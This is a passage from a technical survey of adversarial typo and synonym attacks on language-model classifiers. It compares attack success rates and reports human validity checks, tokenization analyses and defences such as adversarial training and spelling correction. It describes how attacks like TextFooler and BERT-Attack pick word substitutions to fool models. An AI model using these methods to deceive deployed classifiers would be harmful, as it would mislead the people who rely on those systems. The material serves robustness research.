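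The same pattern appeared when they attacked BERT on MultiNLI. Three synonym attacks described below produced text with perplexities of 290 to 577, compared with 666 to 999 for the four typo attacks from the previous section.

### Which substitutions keep the label

Whether a near-synonym changes an inference label depends on whether it makes the sentence more specific or more general. A more specific hypothesis entails the original, as "sprinting" entails "running", and a more general one follows from it.

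| Original label | Hypothesis becomes more specific | Hypothesis becomes more general |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | May change to neutral or contradiction | Stays entailment |
| Neutral | May change to contradiction | May change to entailment |
| Contradiction | Stays contradiction | May change to neutral or entailment |

Negation reverses the effect of making a word more specific. "No dogs are running" entails "No dogs are sprinting" but not "No dogs are moving", so the more specific verb makes the negated sentence a weaker claim.

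The rules are different for the premise. Making it more specific preserves both entailment and contradiction, while making it more general can change either label to neutral.

Most synonym attacks check only how similar two words are, so they can't account for the direction of entailment. "Running" is exactly as similar to "sprinting" as "sprinting" is to "running", but entailment works in only one direction. An attack could therefore pass a strict similarity check and still change the label of an inference pair.

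### How the attacks choose replacement words

TextFooler ranks the words in a text by how much they affect the model's answer, then replaces the most important ones. It finds candidate replacements by comparing word vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

**BERT-Attack** also starts with the important words, but uses a pretrained BERT to suggest replacements for each one. *Adversarial GLUE* explains that these suggestions depend on the rest of the sentence, unlike those from TextFooler's list of similar words.

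BAE uses a masked language model in much the same way. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested BAE-R, a version that replaces words without inserting new ones.

A substitute word can fit the sentence and still change its meaning. In one example, the premise is "The new rights are nice enough", the hypothesis is "Everyone really likes the newest benefits", and the original label is neutral. BERT-Attack replaced "likes" with "hates", while TextFooler and BAE both changed "Everyone" to "Nobody". All three edits led BERT to predict "contradiction", and many people would probably give the same answer.

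Word vectors cause other errors because they can blend a word's different senses. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' examples, TextFooler changed "came into force" to "went into troupes" and "a campaign marred by violence" to "a countryside marred by violence". It also changed "not able to be searched" to "not incapable to be searched", which reverses the meaning.

An attacker has fewer synonyms than typos to choose from. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) defines a word's synonyms as its *k* nearest neighbours among the word vectors, within a maximum distance. The attacker may keep each word or replace it with any of its synonyms, so a sentence of *n* words has up to (*k* + 1)^*n* versions.

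With eight synonyms per word, the ten-word hypothesis from earlier sections has 80 versions with one replacement and about 3.5 billion in total, compared with 1,810 and about 4 × 10^22 for ordinary typos. A synonym attack therefore often has to replace several words.

### Synonym attacks on RoBERTa

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran these attacks on the same RoBERTa models they used to test Charmer, their typo attack, and again changed only the hypothesis. The accuracies under attack in the table are calculated from the success rates and the 88.0% clean accuracy worked out in the previous section.

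| Attack | Success rate, MultiNLI | Mean edit distance, MultiNLI | Accuracy under attack, MultiNLI | Success rate, RTE | Success rate, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90.2% | 10.5 | 8.6% | 74.2% | 76.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 97.6% | 6.6 | About 2% | 31.3% | 70.7% |
| BAE | 67.4% | 6.5 | 28.7% | 64.1% | 41.7% |

Charmer's success rate was at least 97% on all three tasks, and on MultiNLI it needed an average of 1.17 edits. All three synonym attacks did worse on QNLI than TextFooler and BERT-Attack did on MultiNLI, probably because QNLI's hypotheses are longer.

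BERT-Attack's results are less certain than the others. Its success rate on MultiNLI, 97.62%, matches 82 successes out of 84 pairs, but no whole number of successes out of the 880 pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. All the rates reported for BERT-Attack against BERT and RoBERTa fit a sample of about 100 examples. The sample may have been kept this small because the attack can take about four minutes per example on some tasks. If only 84 pairs were attacked, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 99%.

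### Why success rates don't settle which is worse

The attacks change different amounts of text. Replacing "running" with "sprinting" takes four character edits and a typo usually takes one or two, although each alters only one word. TextFooler's mean edit distance of 10.5 probably corresponds to two or three replaced words, while Charmer usually alters one. A synonym attack limited to one word would succeed less often than TextFooler does.

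The specific attack can matter more than whether it uses typos or synonyms. On MultiNLI, success rates range from 53% to 100% for typo attacks and from 67% to 98% for the three synonym attacks. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found a similar spread on tasks other than inference. The synonym attack A2T fooled RoBERTa classifiers on 19% to 38% of the examples they had labelled correctly, while TextFooler fooled the same models on 49% to 67%.

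Success rates also count edits that change the correct label, and automatic similarity scores can't identify those edits. For RoBERTa on MultiNLI, Abad Rocamora and colleagues report an average similarity between original and altered sentences of 0.84 for both Charmer and BAE, 0.83 for BERT-Attack and 0.81 for TextFooler. These scores are too close to show whether typos or synonyms preserve more correct labels, so human readers have to judge that.

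### How often substitutions change the meaning

The best evidence on inference comes from *Adversarial GLUE*, which put typos and synonyms through the same automatic and human checks.

| Attack on MultiNLI | Success rate before the checks | Success rate after the checks | Agreement among readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (typos) | 69.4% | 8.9% | 0.53 |
| BERT-Attack | 65.0% | 2.6% | 0.32 |
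| TextFooler | 61.5% | 1.6% | 0.24 |

The attacks looked about equally strong before the checks, but afterwards the typo attack succeeded more than three times as often as BERT-Attack and nearly six times as often as TextFooler. Some of this difference comes from the automatic checks, which remove examples for reasons other than a change in meaning.

The last column gives a more direct measure, Fleiss' kappa, calculated before the final selection. It measures how far readers agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning complete agreement. Readers found it much harder to agree on what the sentences with substituted words implied, with a kappa of 0.24 for TextFooler compared with 0.53 for TextBugger. If the three labels were equally common, two readers would have given the same label about 49% of the time for TextFooler and 69% for TextBugger.

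Typos had a smaller advantage on QNLI, where readers agreed little on the examples from all three attacks (0.16 for TextBugger, 0.14 for BERT-Attack and 0.05 for TextFooler).

Studies of other tasks mostly point the same way:

- *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) showed crowdworkers pairs of original and replacement words, with and without the surrounding text. They tended to disagree that the replacement kept the meaning, for every attack in the study. The problem was worst when an attack accepted the first 48 or 50 suggestions from a masked language model without also checking word similarity.
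- *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* examined two synonym attacks and found that 38% of their changes introduced grammatical errors. To preserve meaning, the attacks would have needed much stricter similarity limits.
- In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants recognized 60.3% of texts altered by word attacks as the work of a computer, and could pick out the exact altered word about half the time.
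- Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a finding by the creators of TextGrad, another word-substitution attack, that 56.5% of their attacks changed the meaning.

Applying that last figure to TextFooler gives a rough estimate of how much invalid substitutions inflate the measured accuracy loss. If 56.5% of TextFooler's successes on MultiNLI were invalid, and no other substitution would have worked on those pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy under attack would be about 53% instead of 8.6%, a drop of 35 points instead of 79. Because TextFooler is a different attack, its true share of invalid successes could be higher or lower.

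However, *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) asked crowdworkers to classify film reviews before and after its word substitutions, and their accuracy fell by only 2%. This result may not carry over to inference, because a short hypothesis gives readers fewer other clues than a long review does.

People can also produce valid word substitutions that fool a model. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked participants to change words in film reviews under strict rules meant to keep the examples valid. Their changes caused the model to misclassify the review in about half the cases. Synonyms therefore expose a real weakness in these models, even if automatic attacks exaggerate it.

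Two papers from 2026 nevertheless treat word substitution as the greater danger. *RTD-Guard* argues that spelling checkers can often filter out typos, while substitutions have high success rates and preserve meaning. Bouri and colleagues note that spelling correction generally doesn't help against word substitution. A spelling checker indeed has nothing to correct in "Two dogs are sprinting outdoors". The claim that substitutions preserve meaning is weaker, given the human studies above, and Charmer's results against typo correctors suggest that typos aren't so easy to filter.

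### One synonym compared with one typo, without an attacker

Moradi and Samwald compared typos and synonyms without searching for changes that would fool the model. They took their synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and turned "precious stone" into "valued rock", for example. Their five tasks did not include inference, and the closest was sentence similarity. Its scores are correlations with human ratings, like the earlier STS-B results, but multiplied by 100.

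The table shows RoBERTa's scores with at most one change per example. The measures differ by task, so scores are best compared within each row.

| Task | Unaltered text | Seven kinds of character error | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 83.9 | 69.5 to 75.1 | 70.0 |
| Question classification | 93.1 | 60.5 to 80.8 | 73.2 |
| Sentiment analysis | 94.0 | 64.0 to 79.3 | 74.2 |
| Finding names in text | 93.3 | 71.8 to 84.3 | 74.5 |
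| Question answering | 94.9 | 72.5 to 84.1 | 78.1 |

On every task, common misspellings from a list lowered the score the most, followed by synonyms and then the other six types of character error.

This seems to contradict Moradi and Samwald's conclusion that models are generally more sensitive to character errors than to word changes. But their word-level average covers seven types of change, including synonym substitution, which was among the most harmful, and several that had little effect on most tasks, such as repeating a word or changing a verb's tense.

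The typo and synonym columns come from different test designs. The character errors cover the whole test set, which for sentence similarity means 1,379 pairs, and nobody checked them individually. For synonyms, three annotators went through the altered examples, stopping at 200 per task. They corrected labels that no longer applied and removed examples that made no sense.

The smaller sample makes the synonym results much less precise. With 200 pairs, a correlation of 0.70 has a plausible range of roughly 0.62 to 0.76, which includes all the character results for sentence similarity. The score on unaltered text also comes from the full test set, and the 200 examples may have been easier or harder than that set even before any synonyms were substituted.

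In the user study where readers accepted 94% of mostly character-level changes, a second group of examples mixed synonyms with deleted words, added or removed negation and changed word order. Only 39% of these still made sense and fitted their original label. Another 12% needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. The study has no separate figure for synonyms, which were probably less harmful than negation.

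### T5 under synonym substitution

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked five sizes of T5 with word substitutions. They adapted the geometry-inspired attack mentioned above, which needs access to the model's internals. It works in four steps:

1. It calculates how changing each word's vector would affect the model's error, and picks an influential word.
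2. It lists possible replacements and discards any whose vectors aren't similar enough to the original word's.
3. It tries each remaining candidate and keeps the one that moves the text's vector furthest along the direction in which the error changes most.
4. It repeats the process with the altered text, up to a set number of times.

The tasks don't include natural language inference. The closest is MRPC, in which a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. Another, SST-2, is sentiment analysis of film reviews.

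| T5 parameters | MRPC, clean | MRPC, attacked | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 80.5% | 3.3% | 90.8% | 24.2% |
| 220 million | 80.4% | 6.3% | 88.8% | 12.3% |
| 770 million | 89.2% | 19.9% | 87.4% | 5.3% |
| 3 billion | 85.8% | 10.7% | 95.0% | 15.6% |
| 11 billion | 88.8% | 7.1% | 96.6% | 22.5% |

Larger versions of T5 weren't consistently more robust. The 770-million-parameter model did best under attack on MRPC and worst on SST-2. The attack replaced an average of 7% to 12% of the words in MRPC, and some of those replacements may have changed whether the sentences were paraphrases.

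Sorting news articles by topic, where each text again offers many clues, was much easier. There, the largest T5 fell only from 92.1% to 84.7%. (Yang and colleagues list a success rate of 15.3% for this test, but their accuracies imply about 8%.)

T5 did far worse than OPT, a family of models that predict the next token. On MRPC, the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT fell from 91.3% to 78.5%, while the 3-billion-parameter T5 fell from 85.8% to 10.7%. It is unclear whether T5 is that much more fragile or whether the attack works better on it.

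AdvGLUE allows a direct comparison of T5's performance on typos and synonym substitutions, using examples that readers had approved. The scores are averages over AdvGLUE's five tasks, three of which are inference.

| Model | Typos (TextBugger) | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (large) | 67.9% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 57.2% | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| BERT (large) | 32.0% | 42.0% | 45.2% |

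T5 did somewhat worse on synonyms than on typos, RoBERTa did about equally well on both, and BERT did much worse on typos. Differences of a few points may not mean much, because the columns contain different examples and different mixes of tasks. Still, with invalid examples removed, neither type of change is harder for every model.

### Training against one doesn't protect against the other

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used BERT on SST-2 to test whether training a model to withstand typos or synonyms also helps it cope with the other, as it should if both expose the same weakness. They used adversarial training, which runs an attack during fine-tuning and teaches the model to handle the altered text. They trained some models against Charmer, limited to one character edit, and others against TextGrad. Each result is an average over five training runs.

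| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of a one-character attack | Success of TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Against typos | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Against word substitution | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training against typos cut the typo attack's success rate by more than two thirds but made no difference to that of TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. The model's accuracy rose from about 33% to 69% under the typo attack and stayed at about 4% under TextFooler.

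Training against word substitution raised accuracy under TextFooler from about 4% to 23% but lowered clean accuracy by 11.5 points. It didn't help against typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say it made the model more vulnerable to them, but the attack success rate rose by only 3.3 points, from 64.0% to 67.3%, which is less than the standard deviation between training runs (4.9 points).

The comparison slightly favours typo training, because those models were tested against the same attack they were trained on. The models trained against TextGrad were tested against TextFooler, which selects words differently and could replace several of them, while the typo attack could make only one edit. These differences affect how well each kind of training appears to work, but they don't explain why typo training gave no protection against synonyms.

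A likely reason is that typos require the model to learn that certain unfamiliar fragments stand for a familiar word. Synonyms are already familiar words, so the model instead has to learn which differences in meaning it can ignore.

That second lesson could be risky in inference. A sentiment model can safely treat "running" and "sprinting" as the same, but an inference model that does so will get the dogs example wrong. Training against synonyms might therefore reduce clean accuracy more on MultiNLI than it did on SST-2, unless someone first removes the substitutions that change the label.

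## Why models trained on clean text fail on misspelled text

Typos seem to reduce accuracy mainly because the model has rarely seen the fragments of a misspelled word used in place of that word. When Eger and Benz added keyboard typos to RoBERTa's fine-tuning text, the accuracy lost to their heaviest typos fell from 46 points to 9. The misspelled sentences must therefore still have contained most of the information the model needed.

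Take the premise "The mayor's speech will inspire every volunteer", which entails the hypothesis "The speech will inspire people". Someone hits *d* instead of *e* and types "inspird" in the hypothesis. Four things may then go wrong:

1. The tokenizer splits the word into several pieces.
2. Each piece has a vector that the model learned from other words.
3. The model's layers fail to rebuild the word from its pieces and its context.
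4. The word no longer matches "inspire" in the premise.

Researchers have evidence on each of these, but much of it comes from other tasks and from newer models than RoBERTa.

### Splitting a word

BERT's tokenizer cuts "inspird" into *ins*, *pi* and *rd*, according to *Adv-BERT*. Splitting words that have no typo is one way to test whether the splitting itself is harmful.

*From Tokens to Words* examined how Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts the next token, processes split and misspelled words. The researchers took words that normally have their own token, such as "cats", and cut them into two to five pieces at random. In a second test, they put a typo in each word instead. At each layer, they compared the vector of the word's last piece with the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary and checked whether the closest one belonged to the original word.

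| Change to the word | Original word recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Split, spelling correct | Over 80% | 93.2% |
| Typo | About 40% | 66% |

Llama 2 could rebuild most of the split words, so wrong letters seem to cause a problem beyond the splitting. The researchers did not keep the number of pieces equal, though, which could also explain some of the gap.

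Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, found a larger difference on mathematics problems. Making every character a separate token lowered the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model only from 94.1% to 91.4%, but inserting an invisible character after every original one lowered it to 43.4%. These insertions add far more noise than ordinary typing does, but the results show that a large model can handle fragmented text much better than text with inserted characters.

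Small models handle words split into fragments less well than large models do. The score of the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 600 million parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0% when every character became a separate token. RoBERTa is even smaller, so splitting may account for more of its losses.

### Pieces with the wrong meaning

Kumar and colleagues attribute the failures to the tokenizer splitting misspelled words into pieces whose meanings are unrelated to the intended word. BERT's tokenizer splits "communicates" into *communicate* and *s*, whose vectors together approximate the word's meaning fairly well. It splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into *nat*, *ue* and *e*, which are unrelated to nature.

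This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it well. They tried two replacements for BERT's tokenizer, one that keeps whole words and one that uses strings of up to six letters. With 10% of characters replaced, BERT's score for sentence similarity was 0.65 with its own tokenizer and 0.41 and 0.46 with the other two. But the new tokenizers also lowered the score on clean text, from 0.89 to 0.69 and 0.73, because BERT had no vectors for many of their tokens and treated them as unknown.

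Zhuo and colleagues provide better evidence, which they found by accident. When they inserted a visible "A" after every character instead of an invisible symbol, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 3.2%, but inserting two As did less damage. The tokenizer had been joining single As to neighbouring letters to form unrelated tokens. When Zhuo and colleagues forced it to keep every character separate, one A no longer did more damage than two. The letters were the same with either tokenization, so the misleading tokens must have caused the extra errors.

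### Rebuilding the word

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how models put split words back together. They compared pairs of words that share a piece, such as "poor" (*po* + *or*), which Llama 2 rebuilt well, and "error" (*err* + *or*), which it rebuilt badly. They then copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run to see whether the model would produce the representation of "poor".

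Copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. Attention had carried information about the first piece to the last piece.

For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" (*fo* + *lder*) and "food" (*fo* + *od*), copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, closed 53%. This network apparently combines information from the first piece with the last piece.

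Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. When a model rebuilds a word badly, its later predictions get worse. Llama 2 predicted the same next token as it did for the intact word 78% of the time for the best-rebuilt fifth of split words, but only 24% of the time for the worst-rebuilt fifth.

A model can misread a word even when the tokenizer keeps most of it intact. Llama 2 handled "advanced" well when it was split into *ad* + *vanced*, but badly when it was split into *advance* + *d*. In the second case, it treated the *d* as the start of a new word and predicted continuations such as "raft", to make "draft". RoBERTa also uses the tokens that come after a word, so it may avoid this mistake.

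These experiments used only correctly spelled words. If typos go through the same process, "inspird" gives the model pieces that it has rarely or never had to combine into "inspire".

#### How much the context helps

A model could also guess a damaged word from the rest of the sentence. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) tested how much information the context provides. They collected 2.55 million sentences containing words such as "form" and "from", which become identical if a reader ignores the order of the inner letters. They hid the word and compared the scores BERT gave to the possible originals. The correct word scored highest 96.6% of the time.

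Repairing a typo is harder than this task, in which BERT chose from a list of candidates, usually two, and the rest of the sentence was clean. Many of the pairs are also easy because the words have different grammatical roles, like "could" and "cloud". For "spectre", where the alternative was "sceptre", BERT was right only 39% of the time.

The context in inference sentences is often less useful for working out a misspelled word. In "The speech will ___ people", the missing word could be "inspire", "bore" or "anger", and the label depends on which it is. The premise contains "inspire", but copying words from the premise would be a poor general strategy because many hypotheses are deliberately written to differ from it.

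There is also some evidence that models repair a word mainly from its pieces rather than from context. *From Tokens to Words* gave Llama 2 the 100 tokens before each word, and recovery rates were only slightly lower without them.

#### Looking for the parts that repair typos

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) looks for the parts of larger models that respond to typos. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition. For comparison, they also split the correctly spelled word into as many tokens as the typo produced.

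They then switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to typos. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, this lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%. It lowered accuracy on clean definitions even more, from 100% to 84%. Switching off random neurons had little effect on either. The "typo neurons" therefore seem to have a general function that the model also needs for clean text.

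The evidence for special attention heads is weaker. (A head is one of several attention units in a layer.) The heads that responded most to typos spread their attention widely over the text, which could mean they were gathering context. But in the two larger Gemma models, switching off random heads did more harm than switching off these. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the parts that repair typos from the parts that typos disrupt. They did not test natural language inference because its examples vary so much in difficulty that the effect of typos would be hard to see.

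#### Writing out a corrected version

Larger models can also write out the corrected text before answering. In Zhuo and colleagues' test with one invisible character after each letter, Qwen3 solved 93% of the problems it first rewrote correctly, 28% of those it rewrote with mistakes, and 33% of those it didn't rewrite.

Easier problems may be easier both to rewrite and to solve, so these figures alone don't prove that rewriting helps. But instructing the model to remove the noise raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, so rewriting probably does help.

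A fine-tuned RoBERTa or T5 gives only a label, so its layers have to repair the word without any written draft.

### Losing the match with the premise

Whether typos push models towards "neutral", as suggested earlier, depends on how heavily the models rely on words that the two sentences share. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI. They grouped the sentence pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, and merged neutral and contradiction into a single "non-entailment" label.

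| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 17.6% | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 95.9% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60% to under 80% | 91.5% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40% to under 60% | 85.8% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20% to under 40% | 78.5% | 93.8% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
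| Above 0% but under 20% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 77.2% | 93.6% | 61.6% | 95.2% |

Both models miss more entailments when the premise and hypothesis share fewer words. This bias seems to come from fine-tuning. Rajaee and colleagues found that a pretrained BERT showed no preference for either label before it was trained on inference examples, but a few examples were enough to create one.

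The table allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy RoBERTa could lose to a typo through lost overlap alone. In an eight-word hypothesis, misspelling a shared word removes an eighth of the possible matches. A change of that size is associated with a drop of about 3 to 6 points in RoBERTa's accuracy on entailments. If a third of the pairs are entailments and half of the typos hit a shared word, lost overlap would account for about 0.5 to 1 of the 4.7 points that RoBERTa lost overall to one typo.

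Even that may be too high, because pairs with little overlap are often harder for other reasons, as when "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside". Lower overlap also tends to improve accuracy on labels other than entailment. Lost matches are therefore probably a minor cause of the accuracy lost to a single typo, though they could matter more when many words are misspelled.

#### Evidence from added phrases

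The usual evidence for a shift towards "neutral" comes from a different kind of test, which adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. Naik and colleagues tested six models and found that 33% to 39% of each model's errors on unaltered text were "neutral" answers. With the added phrase, the share rose to 74% to 86% for five of the models and to 43% for the stacked BiLSTM.

In the same test, Aspillaga and colleagues found that BERT and XLNet often changed entailments to neutral. RoBERTa mostly made the opposite mistake and labelled neutral pairs as entailments, which lower overlap can't explain.

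An added phrase is also a poor substitute for a typo, because it lowers the share of matching words by making the hypothesis longer but leaves every original word readable. Neither group breaks down its typo results by label, so it is still only a reasonable guess that typos shift predictions towards "neutral", and that guess is rather doubtful for RoBERTa.

### Why inference is exposed

A short hypothesis contains few other words that can make up for one the model misreads. In "The speech will inspire people", for example, no other word can replace the meaning lost if the model misreads "inspire".

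*Adv-BERT* offers indirect support from question answering, where the model must match a short question with a longer passage, much as it matches a hypothesis with a premise. A typo in one randomly selected word of the question lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 35.6%. A similar typo in a film review sentence lowered sentiment accuracy only from 92.9% to 86.1%.

Scoring exact answers is stricter than scoring two-way sentiment labels, so the drops aren't directly comparable. A score that gives credit for partly correct answers still fell from 88.2 to 60.5.

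Most typos in a hypothesis don't change the model's answer, though. RoBERTa's loss of 4.7 points means it can usually either work out the misspelled word or answer without it.

### Which words matter most

It seems obvious that misspelling "inspire" should do more harm than misspelling "the", but the evidence conflicts. Naik and colleagues put typos only in content words (nouns and adjectives) or only in function words (conjunctions, pronouns and articles) of MultiNLI hypotheses:

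| Model | Accuracy with a typo in a content word | Accuracy with a typo in a function word |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Stacked BiLSTM with character input | 68.3% | 69.9% |
| RiverCorners | 66.6% | 68.4% |
| InferSent | 58.3% | 57.5% |

Content words mattered slightly more for two of the models and slightly less for the other two. Naik and colleagues suggest that many content words are names for which the models already had no vector, so a typo would change little.

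*Adv-BERT* found large differences between words. It ranked them by gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in a word's vector, and then misspelled one word per example:

| Task and measure | Clean | Most informative word | Random word | Least informative word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | 92.9% | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| Question answering, exact answers | 80.4% | 23.6% | 35.6% | 41.8% |

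Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

- "Informative" doesn't mean the same as "content word". The gradient picks out the words to which the model is most sensitive, whatever their part of speech. A noun may have nothing to do with the label.
- Naik and colleagues left verbs and adverbs out of both groups. These include "inspire" in the example above and, under the usual classification, "not".
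- *Adv-BERT* selected its typos. Its program tries various misspellings of the selected word and keeps the most harmful one. This probably applies to the "random word" results too, because ten typos lowered sentiment accuracy to 39.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Naik and colleagues placed their typos blindly.
- To most of Naik and colleagues' models, "teh" and a misspelled noun are the same unknown word, while BERT receives different pieces for each.

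The stacked BiLSTM's results hint that the missing verbs and adverbs matter. With typos in any word of the hypothesis, it scored 43.0% for swaps and 47.7% for keyboard errors, both lower than its scores with typos in content words or function words. The other three models do not show this pattern, so the evidence is weak.

The first and third differences probably explain most of the conflict. The studies addressed different questions, and neither tested random typos in different kinds of words on a modern inference model. RoBERTa is probably most sensitive to typos in the words that determine the label, including short ones such as "not" and "no". But the question-answering results show that even the least informative word can matter a lot when the text is short.

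Readers also notice typos that hardly affect BERT, such as a misspelled "it", more easily than typos in informative words. In *Adv-BERT*, ten readers had three seconds per sentence to spot any typos. With five typos per sentence, they noticed something wrong in about 41 of 100 sentences when the typos were in the least informative words, but in only 19 when they were in the most informative ones. The gap may be partly because the program can put several typos in the same informative word.

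### What models learn from misspellings in web text

Even when their fine-tuning text is clean, RoBERTa and T5 have already been trained on typos, because the web pages in their pretraining text contain plenty of misspellings. A model can learn from the surrounding words that "teh" means "the".

Aspillaga and colleagues misspelled every word they could in the passages of a question-answering test, and their results fit this explanation. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

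| Misspellings in the passage | RoBERTa | XLNet | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 85.2% | 82.5% |
| Real misspellings from a list | 54.9% | 57.4% | 47.7% |
| Swapped letters | 46.1% | 43.0% | 33.8% |
| Keyboard errors | 30.4% | 27.2% | 23.1% |

Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that the models coped best with real misspellings because they had seen such misspellings in pretraining. That test was also easier because words with no recorded misspelling stayed unchanged. The swap and keyboard tests both altered every word, so unchanged words don't affect the comparison between them. Swaps may do less harm than keyboard errors because people make them more often, or because the resulting pieces have vectors closer to the original word's. Aspillaga and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right.

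This protection can only be partial. A few misspellings are common, but a long word has hundreds of possible ones, and most are too rare for a model to learn individually.

#### Training on scrambled words

Sperduti and Moreo show how much a model can learn when misspellings are consistent. They pretrained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, using either normal text or text with the inner letters of every longer word sorted alphabetically, so that "because" became "bacesue". They measured how well each model did natural language inference on its own kind of text.

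| Pretraining text | Training steps | MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500,000 | 77.1% |
| Scrambled | 500,000 | 70.7% |
| Scrambled | 2 million | 77.0% |

With four times as much training, the model for scrambled text did as well as the one for normal text. BERT therefore doesn't need correct spelling to learn inference. A model trained on clean text loses accuracy on misspelled text because the spellings differ from those in its training data.

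The scrambling was much more regular than real typos, though. "Because" always became "bacesue", so to the model it was another word with a consistent meaning. A person might type "becuase" one day and "becasue" the next.

A word can be misspelled in many ways, which may explain why fine-tuning on misspelled text doesn't recover all the lost accuracy. In Kumar and colleagues' similarity test, BERT still did much worse on misspelled text after fine-tuning on text with just as many typos. The training set had only 5,749 sentence pairs, far too few to cover most possible misspellings.

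### How to find the cause in a particular model

Anyone with a fine-tuned inference model can test these explanations by making several versions of the same sentence pairs. It's best to start with pairs whose two sentences share an important word, and to misspell that word.

| Version | What the model receives | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "inspire" in both sentences | – | – |
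| Split | Correct spelling in the hypothesis, cut into as many pieces as the typo | Clean | Cost of splitting |
| Typo | "inspird" in the hypothesis | Split | Cost of the wrong letters |
| Word removed | Hypothesis without the word | Typo | Whether the pieces help or mislead |
| Same typo twice | "inspird" in both sentences | Typo | Cost of the lost match |

Tsuji and colleagues used the split version as their control. This requires giving the model the token IDs directly, because the tokenizer would otherwise rejoin the word. If accuracy is 90% on clean text, 89% on split text and 85% with the typo, splitting accounts for one percentage point of the loss and the wrong letters for four.

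If accuracy is lower with the typo than with the word removed, the subword pieces of the misspelled word are misleading the model. If accuracy rises when the same typo is also put in the premise, even though this damages the premise, the mismatch between the two sentences caused part of the loss.

The next step is to sort the errors in three ways:

1. **By token count.** Group the typos by how many extra pieces they create. Accuracy should fall as the number rises if splitting is the main cause.
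2. **By word type.** Compare nouns, verbs, function words and negations, using words of similar length, since long words break into more pieces. Each group needs several thousand pairs to reveal a difference of one or two points.
3. **By sentence and label.** Put the typo in the premise, then in the hypothesis, and count every change from one label to another. A shift towards "neutral" would show up as more entailments becoming neutral than neutral pairs becoming entailments.

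A final test is to fine-tune two copies of the model, one on clean text and one on text with typos, and evaluate both on new typos. The part of the drop that disappears with fine-tuning on typos comes from unfamiliar spellings. Relabeling a sample of the pairs would help show whether the rest comes from the model.

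## Reducing the loss: spelling correction, noisy training and robust encodings

Fine-tuning on misspelled text is usually the best remedy for accidental typos. It can recover much of the lost accuracy and lowers accuracy on clean text by only a point or two, but it gives little protection against deliberate attacks. Robust encodings, which give similarly spelled words the same code, are far more effective against attacks on MultiNLI. However, they reduce clean accuracy by 15.5 points and protect the model only if the attacker's misspellings follow certain rules.

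### Correcting the text before the model reads it

Many companies run a spelling corrector on text before passing it to a language model. Sperduti and Moreo argue that this can't solve the whole problem, partly because some words have more than one standard spelling, such as "labor" and "labour".

Pruthi and colleagues designed a corrector specifically to resist attacks. It is a small BiLSTM that takes in the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same input, and swapping inner letters has no effect. They trained it on film reviews full of random typos, with the original words as the correct answers.

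The corrector can output only 10,000 words. It labels anything else "unknown", and Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling those words:

- **Pass-through** leaves the word as typed.
- **Neutral word** replaces it with "a", which gives the classifier almost no information about the label.
- **Background model** sends it to a second corrector, trained on more reviews and able to output about 78,000 words.

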